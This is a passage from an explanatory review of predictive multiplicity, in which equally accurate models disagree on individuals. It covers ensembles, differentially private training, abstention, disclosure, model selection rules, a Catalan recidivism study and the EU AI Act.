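Far fewer models were enough in the experiments. Combining 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data reduced the largest spreads between ensembles to the level of the original random forests. For 30 models, the bound guarantees only that two ensembles will agree within 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is almost no guarantee. The practical case for small ensembles therefore rests on the experiments. The claim that ensembles stay fair also rests on the experiments, in which their fairness gaps remained at or below 0.06. The researchers acknowledge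 that averaging fair models does not always produce a fair one.

Stable scores do not guarantee stable decisions. If half the models score a person 0 and half score her 1, every large ensemble will score her close to 0.5, but which side of the threshold she falls on will still depend on which models are in the ensemble. If the models split 60 to 40, two single models disagree 48% of the time and two ensembles of 31 models disagree about 22% of the time. The researchers' theorem about decisions therefore assumes that few people have ensemble scores near the threshold, but people on whom the models split about evenly are the most likely to have such scores.

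*Model Agreement via Anchoring* (Eaton, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that a developer can estimate from data. It limits how much two independently built stacks of models differ, where a stack uses a regression to learn how to weight its models. If $R_k$ is the expected squared error of a stack of $k$ models, the expected squared difference between two such stacks is at most $4(R_k - R_{2k})$. If doubling a stack from 10 models to 20 lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.199, two 10-model stacks typically differ by about 0.06 or less (the square root of 0.004). The bound holds even when the models are inaccurate. But it applies to an average over people, so a few could still get very different scores.

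### Privacy noise as a source of conflict

Developers who train on medical or financial records may want to guarantee that the finished model reveals little about any one person in the data. The standard guarantee is differential privacy. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one person's record, and let $T(D)$ be the model that results from training on $D$. Training is differentially private if, for every set $A$ of possible models,

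$$\Pr[T(D)\in A] \;\le\; e^{\eta}\,\Pr[T(D')\in A] + \delta$$

Lower values of the parameter $\eta$ give a stronger privacy guarantee. Most papers write it as ε, but it is unrelated to the error tolerance. The other parameter, $\delta$, is a small allowance for exceptions. If $\delta$ is zero and $\eta$ is 0.5, adding one person's record can multiply the probability of any result by at most 1.65. At $\eta = 2.5$, the limit is about 12.

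Private training methods add random noise to meet their privacy guarantee. Kulynych and colleagues show that models with the same guarantee can make conflicting predictions because they drew different noise. Ordinary logistic regression typically has a single best solution for a given dataset, so retraining produces the same model. The private version produces a different model on each run, so the noise introduces multiplicity.

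They measure the conflict for each person by pairwise disagreement, which is $2p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the retrained models say "yes", and double it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

$$\mu = 4p(1-p)$$

One of their examples is a 56-year-old patient in a mammography dataset whose tumour was malignant. With strong privacy ($\eta = 0.5$), 42% of the models classified it as benign and 58% as malignant, so the disagreement between models was $4 \times 0.42 \times 0.58$, or about 97%. With weaker privacy ($\eta = 2.5$), disagreement was about 55%, which corresponds to roughly 84% of models classifying the tumour correctly.

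For the simplest method, which adds noise to the weights of a finished logistic regression, they derive $p$ exactly. It depends only on the distance between the person's original score and the cut-off, relative to the amount of noise. When that distance is one standard deviation of the noise, 84% of models agree and disagreement is 0.53. If the noise doubles, 69% agree and disagreement rises to 0.85.

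Stronger privacy also makes the models worse, which complicates the comparison. Accuracy, measured as the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, averaged 85% at $\eta = 2.5$. It averaged 76% at the stronger privacy setting, $\eta = 0.5$, and varied much more from model to model. On a dataset of credit-card applications, the equivalent figure at $\eta = 0.5$ was 52%, barely better than guessing, so the near-total disagreement there is weak evidence of how much equally good models disagree. The researchers kept the weaker models because selecting models by accuracy would have broken the privacy guarantee.

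The researchers also tested whether lower accuracy fully explains the disagreement between models. On artificial data, they compared models with similar accuracy and found that disagreement still depended on the privacy level. For some cases, it rose from 0 to 0.8 when accuracy was only one percentage point below that of the best non-private model. A more accurate private method would therefore not necessarily make decisions less arbitrary.

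### The cost of an audit

Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement before deployment by retraining the model many times with different seeds. The number of retrainings needed grows only logarithmically with the number of people. By the formula they prove, estimating each person's disagreement to within 0.08 with 95% confidence takes about 4,800 retrainings for one person, 13,800 for 1,000 people and 22,800 for a million.

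This is practical for a logistic regression on a few hundred records but not for a large neural network. The researchers retrained their own image classifiers only 50 times per privacy level. With 50 retrainings, the bound allows an error of up to 0.95, so it guarantees almost nothing. They note that the bound is pessimistic and that they measured a smaller error in a test.

A small audit can still find conflict between models, even if it can't measure the conflict precisely. If a tenth of all retrained models would decide a person's case differently from the rest, 50 runs will include at least one dissenter more than 99% of the time. Five runs will miss the conflict 59% of the time, so agreement among a handful of models is only weak evidence that there is none. A company that can't afford even five full runs could repeat only the last stage of training, as Gomez and colleagues did with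 their toxicity detectors, but this would miss any conflict that arises in earlier stages.

Disagreement figures for private models depend on the sensitive training data, so publishing them can reveal something about that data. Declining to decide the cases with high disagreement can do the same. Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether anyone can do either without weakening the privacy guarantee.

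### Larger models and abstention

*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* reports more encouraging results for ordinary training, without privacy noise or fairness constraints. The researchers trained 1,500 neural networks on five medical image datasets. For each dataset and network design, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. The share of images on which the copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound.

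They then compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with a larger version of 19.5 million. An image is stable if all 50 copies give it the same diagnosis.

| Dataset | Accuracy, smaller network | Accuracy, larger network | Change in share of stable images (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.0% | 99.1% | −0.6 |
| Abdominal CT | 95.2% | 95.9% | −0.6 |
| Retinal scans | 86.7% | 91.1% | +9.9 |
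| Chest X-rays | 83.0% | 82.8% | +0.1 |
| Breast ultrasound | 84.7% | 89.1% | +12.8 |

The larger network reduced conflict substantially on the two datasets where it was clearly more accurate, but made little difference on the others. This is evidence against an earlier argument by Black and colleagues that more complex models vary more and so conflict more. The result is consistent with a proof by Eaton and colleagues that two networks close to the best possible for their size must largely agree if doubling the size would barely reduce the error.

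The averages don't show that predictions became less stable for some patients. On breast ultrasound, 34 of the 156 test images became stable with the larger network, but 14 that had been stable became unstable. The study probably also understates how much the copies conflict in total, because every copy started from the same pretrained network and only the last layer's starting weights varied.

The study's other remedy is an ensemble that gives a diagnosis only if all its members agree, and otherwise abstains and refers the case to a human expert. This deals with the evenly split cases that averaging decides by chance. If the models split evenly on a patient, an ensemble of ten will be unanimous only about once in 500 times. But the ensemble decides fewer cases. Even when 90% of models agree on a patient, an ensemble of ten will abstain about 65% of the time.

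The researchers measured how often a second predictor of the same kind confirmed the first one's diagnosis. With one of the four designs, using ensembles of ten networks instead of single networks raised the rate from 94.6% to 96.2% on retinal scans and from 95.9% to 97.5% on abdominal CT. These gains are conservative, because a case doesn't count as confirmed if the second ensemble abstains. On breast ultrasound, the rate fell for two of the four designs, for one of them from 90.0% to 87.9%.

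Abstention may also help with group fairness. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a study by Cooper and colleagues in which declining to make highly uncertain predictions noticeably improved group fairness. But abstention only catches mistakes on which the models disagree. Some of the chest X-rays got the same wrong diagnosis from model after model, and an ensemble would give that diagnosis instead of abstaining.

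## What to do when several models are equally good

### Disclosing the conflict

Calmon and his co-authors mainly ask developers to disclose when equally good models make conflicting predictions. Hsu and Calmon want developers to measure this multiplicity before deployment and report it in the model card. They think conflicting predictions about even one person are worth reporting in fields such as criminal justice and education. They accept that a search for equally good models will usually miss some of the conflicts, but they consider an underestimate better than the usual practice of reporting nothing.

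They also suggest showing stakeholders a small set of models that disagree. Their procedure starts with one competing model picked at random, then repeatedly adds whichever model most increases the average Rashomon Capacity across the dataset. On the COMPAS data, ten models chosen this way captured most of the variation in scores among 163. A court given these ten could see how much a defendant's score depends on the choice of model, then decide whether to average the scores or resolve the conflict another way.

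The ten models do not show how common the conflict is, because the procedure favours models that disagree. If only one of the 163 gives a defendant a low score, that model may well be among the ten, and the court would see a split of nine to one instead of 162 to one. A developer who uses this method should also report how all the competing models split.

Kulynych and colleagues go further and want developers to reconsider using a model at all if an audit finds high disagreement, either overall or for particular groups. On Indonesian survey data about contraception, predictions conflicted more for people aged 16 to 30 than for people between 30 and 40, a difference that an average over everyone would hide.

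Disclosure requires computing time from the developer, but it helps an affected person only if she receives the information and it concerns her own case. An applicant who reads in a model card that 30% of predictions are ambiguous still doesn't know whether hers is one of them.

Disagreement figures for individuals can also leak private training data, as Kulynych and colleagues concede. A differential privacy guarantee covers one trained model, but measuring disagreement requires training many models on the same records. Under the simplest rule for combining guarantees, the privacy parameters add up, so 50 models at $\eta = 0.5$ have a combined parameter of 25. One person's record could then multiply the probability of a result by up to about 70 billion, compared with 1.65 for a single model, so the combined guarantee offers almost no protection.

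### Choosing a model for a reason

When several models are equally accurate, a developer can choose among them on other grounds. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, treat this as an opportunity. A lender could choose a model that doesn't use postcodes, which can stand in for race, or the model with the smallest gap in approval rates between groups. It could also prefer a model that relies on things applicants can change, so that rejected applicants have a realistic way to qualify later.

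They argue that American law already pushes lenders in this direction. In 2022, the official commentary on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibited practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, even unintentionally, unless they met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not reasonably meet as well. Lenders need to predict default accurately. If an equally accurate model has smaller disparities, a lender that deploys the more discriminatory one risks liability, so it has reason to search for alternatives. But the Act itself does not state this rule, so the duty depends on how regulators and courts interpret the Act.

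In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) object to the standard practice of searching for a single good model, because good models can differ greatly in complexity, fairness and the variables they use. They also report that datasets with many good models tend to have some that are both simple and accurate. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that for most problems with noisy outcomes and data in rows and columns, very sparse models perform about as well as complicated ones. Lending and parole data are usually of this kind. A sparse model uses few variables, so an affected person has a better chance of understanding and challenging it.

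Black and colleagues also worry that this freedom removes the usual justification for a model, that no other could be as accurate. They cite a study of 500,000 credit files in which the three American credit bureaus' scores differed by at least 50 points for 29% of consumers. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale took this as evidence of arbitrary assessment, though the same variation can give a rejected consumer a second chance with another lender.

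Developers can also abuse the freedom to choose. In one example that Black and colleagues cite, two credit models make identical predictions, but one appears to rely on gender and the other on income and tax payments. A lender could deploy the second, which doesn't appear to rely on gender, without changing any outcomes.

They propose a "meta-rule", a documented set of criteria that a model must meet, with a reason for each. A lender might require that a model be over 95% accurate, use only recent banking activity, and approve creditworthy applicants at nearly equal rates in every group. The developer should also record the limits of its budget and data, so that an auditor can judge whether the developer searched hard enough.

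Kulynych and colleagues reply that this opportunity may not exist under differential privacy. A developer can't steer the random noise towards a fairer model, and discarding models after seeing their results would break the privacy guarantee unless a special mechanism accounted for the selection. A fair model can therefore arise only by chance. This objection limits the opportunity view but does not refute it, because the objection does not apply to ordinary training. Even in private training, a developer can exclude postcodes before looking at the data.

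### Whether a stated reason is enough

Outside private training, the two views are largely compatible. On both views, accuracy alone cannot justify deploying one model over another. A meta-rule gives people something to contest, since a rejected applicant can dispute the criteria or ask for evidence that the lender followed them.

How much this helps her depends on which models would have accepted her. If all of them fail the criteria, the lender can explain why it didn't use them, for instance because they would have wrongly rejected more women. But if at least one meets every criterion, the lender's stated reasons do not explain her rejection. Black and colleagues expect such ties to remain and propose further rules for resolving them.

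They cite the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that nobody is entitled to one equally accurate model over another. Kim uses this argument to defend employers who choose a less discriminatory model, since a rejected candidate has no claim to the model under which he would have been hired. The same argument counts against a loan applicant who wants the lender to use the model that favours her. The lender may still owe her a reason for its choice of model, even if it does not owe her the loan.

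### Deciding by chance

Black and colleagues distinguish arbitrary choices, which a developer makes without thinking or noticing, from random ones, which the developer deliberately leaves to chance. They describe three ways to resolve the remaining ties. The table compares these with a fourth rule, which always favours the individual, using the example of a loan applicant whom 30% of the competing models would approve.

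| Rule | What the developer does | Her chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Follows the most common prediction | 0% |
| A draw for each decision | Picks a model at random every time | 30% each time she applies |
| One draw for everyone | Picks one model at random and keeps it | 30% before the draw, then 0% or 100% |
| The individual's favour | Approves her if any model would | 100% |

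They recommend the majority vote for governments, which have a special duty to be consistent. Drawing a model at random for each decision suits frequent, low-stakes choices, such as which advertisement to show. For hiring and lending, they suggest that each company draw its own model, so that the same people are not rejected everywhere.

Chance can also be a fair way to allocate something scarce. Black and colleagues cite Perry and Zarsky, who give the example of public housing for equally needy applicants. But conflicting predictions may only show that the models aren't accurate enough to rank two applicants, not that the applicants have equal claims. A lottery is still defensible if nobody can show that either applicant has the better claim, but a developer should first check whether more data would settle the question.

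The single draw is harder to defend to the person it affects because it happens before she applies. Her odds are the same whether a company chooses its model by a documented draw or trains one model with an unexamined random seed. Documentation lets her challenge the decision to use chance, but it doesn't improve her odds.

### Deciding in the individual's favour

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tests the fourth rule on data from Catalonia. Prisons there have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to inform decisions about parole and sentence conditions. The researchers obtained records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019. They counted people as recidivists if they returned to prison for a crime committed within five years of release.

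The researchers trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points for each risk factor. They then searched for versions with an error rate within one percentage point of the best one found and small gaps in error rates by age, sex and nationality. They found 78 and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of the people, and two models picked at random agreed on 91% of predictions. The researchers also proved a lower limit on the average agreement between pairs of models. For 78 models that are wrong 35% of the time, roughly the error rate of their basic scoring system, the limit is 54%. The models therefore agreed far more than their accuracy required, even though their points for each factor varied widely.

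Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements on the models may have reduced the conflict. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* found the opposite in an experiment with job applicants. Neural networks conflicted more when the researchers selected them for equal accuracy across groups as well as overall accuracy. A meta-rule may therefore leave few ties or many, so a developer has to measure how many remain.

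For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns. They base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle of deciding for the defendant when in doubt. They describe it as a built-in appeal, since it gives a prisoner what a successful objection would have won, even if he never learns that the models conflict. These were the results for the 2019 group:

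| Model | Accuracy | Recidivists rated low-risk | Non-recidivists rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 71.5% | 84.3% | 5.2% |
| CatBoost (a complex tree-based model) | 63.6% | 12.1% | 46.6% |
| Basic scoring system | 64.6% | 17.0% | 43.0% |
| Lowest score from 78 models | 71.2% | 31.1% | 27.8% |

About 29% of the group were recidivists. Compared with the basic scoring system, the lowest-score rule would have wrongly rated about 200 fewer people as high-risk but missed nearly 80 more recidivists. Deciding whether that is a good exchange requires weighing public safety against liberty, which accuracy doesn't measure.

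The gain in accuracy may not carry over to other settings. The researchers could not yet identify non-recidivists among the people released later, so recidivists made up about 55% of the training data. Models trained on such data tend to overestimate risk, and a rule that lowers scores corrects for this. Part of the gain may also come from the search for fairer models, which the researchers did not run for the basic system.

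The rule's result also depends on how many models the developer collects. Adding a model can lower a person's score but never raise it, so with enough models almost everyone could be rated low-risk. A prison service would have to decide in advance which models to include. Singh and Castillo defend the rule for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the individual. It would not work for public housing, because a city cannot give a flat to everyone who scores well on at least one model.

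### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in education, employment and essential services. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Article 11 and Annex IV require technical documentation for the authorities, including the degree of accuracy for "specific persons". Article 13 requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to give similar information "when appropriate" to the organisations that use them (deployers).

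In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) read these articles together as requiring information about how well a system performs for individuals. They propose measuring this by how much competing models conflict. They argue that if half of the models accept a job applicant and half reject her, none of them can make a reliable prediction about her, however accurate they are overall.

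That measure is their proposal and does not appear in the Act. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", but they leave out "or groups of persons" when they quote it. Because of those words, a provider could argue that accuracy figures for each group are enough. They acknowledge that the Act gives no criteria for selecting the persons, and present their method as one possible way to comply.

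Frohnapfel and colleagues also describe the timing as unsettled. The Act as adopted scheduled most duties for high-risk systems for August 2026 or August 2027, but the technical standards then fell behind schedule, and the European Commission proposed amendments in a package called the Digital Omnibus. They wrote before the outcome of that proposal was known, so the original dates may no longer hold.

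Their measure for one person is the conflict ratio. If $n_1(x)$ competing models predict "yes" for person $x$ and $n_0(x)$ predict "no", it is the share of models in the minority:

$$c(x) = \frac{\min\{n_0(x),\, n_1(x)\}}{n_0(x)+n_1(x)}$$

It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. For a whole dataset, δ-ambiguity is the share of people whose conflict ratio exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

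$$A_\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[c(x_i) > \delta]$$

When the threshold $\delta$ is 0, this is ordinary ambiguity. A higher threshold leaves out cases where a large majority of the models agree. If 35 models split 30 to 5, the conflict ratio is 0.14, so the case counts at a threshold of 0 but not at 0.4.

Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend looking for competing models by varying the training data as well as the settings and random seeds. In their main experiments, changing only the settings and seeds missed much of the conflict between models. A few hundred models can be enough. On a version of the COMPAS data, 500 decision trees gave an ambiguity of 48%, compared with 52% for the complete set of over two million.

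But their error tolerance in the main experiments was loose. The best model for predicting employment from American census data was 77.6% accurate, and they counted any model within ten percentage points of it as competing. With their 7,000 test cases, the Clopper–Pearson rule would allow only about two points. Some of the conflict they found may therefore come from models that are clearly worse.

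They want providers to give deployers a tool that computes the conflict ratio for each new person, and deployers to send high-conflict cases to a human. They say this advice to deployers goes beyond the Act's current duties. The applicant would still depend on the deployer, because under Articles 11 and 13 the information goes to authorities and deployers, not to her.

*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* examines Canadian discrimination law, where the *Moore* test requires a complainant to show that she has a protected characteristic, that she suffered an adverse impact, and that the characteristic was a factor in that impact. In the paper's hypothetical example, an Ontario employer chooses between two hiring models that perform equally well and are equally fair to groups, but give conflicting predictions more often for candidates from an ethnic minority. These candidates are less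 able to predict the outcome, decide where to apply or learn how to improve. The paper argues that courts should treat this burden as discrimination unless the employer can justify it.

The argument is untested, and the paper contains no real case. Its experiment compared people by perceived gender, so the ethnic disparity in the example is an assumption. The example also assumes that the employer told the candidate about the competing models, which few real candidates could expect.

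Discrimination law does not help a person whose arbitrary rejection is unrelated to a protected characteristic. This is true even if every employer in a sector uses the same model and she can't find work anywhere. Black and colleagues point out a similar gap in American credit law. Lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, but they have to justify their method only if someone shows that it disproportionately harms a protected group.

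*The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* suggests that competition law could help by preventing one hiring model from dominating a sector. For instance, regulators might stop a developer from being the sole owner of its training data, but companies that share data may still reject the same people. More competition would not help someone who faces a single decision-maker by design, such as a country's immigration authority.
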